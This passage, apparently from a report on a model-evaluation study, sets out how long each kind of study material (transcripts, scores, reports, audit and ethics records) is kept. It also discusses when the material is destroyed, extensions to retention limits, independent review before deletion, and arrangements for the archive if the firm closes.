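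| Other transcripts and participants' notes | 6 months after the final report | Judgement |
| Coded scores, analysis code and harmless task sheet | Indefinitely | Judgement |
| Full report | 5 years | Judgement, except for redacted passages |
| Description of the study for the AI Office | 10 years after the model goes on the EU market | Voluntary code |
| Passages redacted from required public documents | 5 years | Law in California; in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
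| Illinois audit report | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Law, from 2028 |
| Export records | 5 years | Law |
| Ethics board's records and consent forms | 3 years after the study ends | Law if the study has federal support, otherwise judgement |
| Access log and destruction record | 5 years after the last file they cover is gone | Judgement |

The 12-month limit on submissions is the easiest to dispute. It gives a reviewer time to visit and re-mark a sample, but criticism of a study sometimes comes much later, and a researcher focused on replication might want five years. A compromise would be to keep four of the 20 submissions for training later graders, chosen to cover a range of scores but exclude the best plan. The firm could still check whether its grading had become stricter, though it could no longer recalculate the original result.

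Before destroying the rest of the material, the firm should invite an independent reviewer to examine it and publish a verdict. Nobody can repeat the review after the material is gone, so outsiders will have to rely on that verdict and the coded scores.

A limit measured from an event, such as "until the company has fixed the problem", works only if someone notices the event. If the engineer responsible changes jobs, the files could be kept forever, so the rows with such limits also have a fixed limit. The person in charge of the material can extend the fixed limit, but only in writing, for a stated reason and for a set time. If no one asks for an extension, the firm deletes the files.

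The schedule must also be followed if the firm closes. A bankrupt firm's administrator may sell its computers without knowing what is on them, and an unpaid cloud bill could leave the files in an account that nobody monitors. The contract should name an organisation that will take over the archive or destroy it, and set aside money for this. For a study of this size, the work would take a few days of someone's time and a new set of disks.
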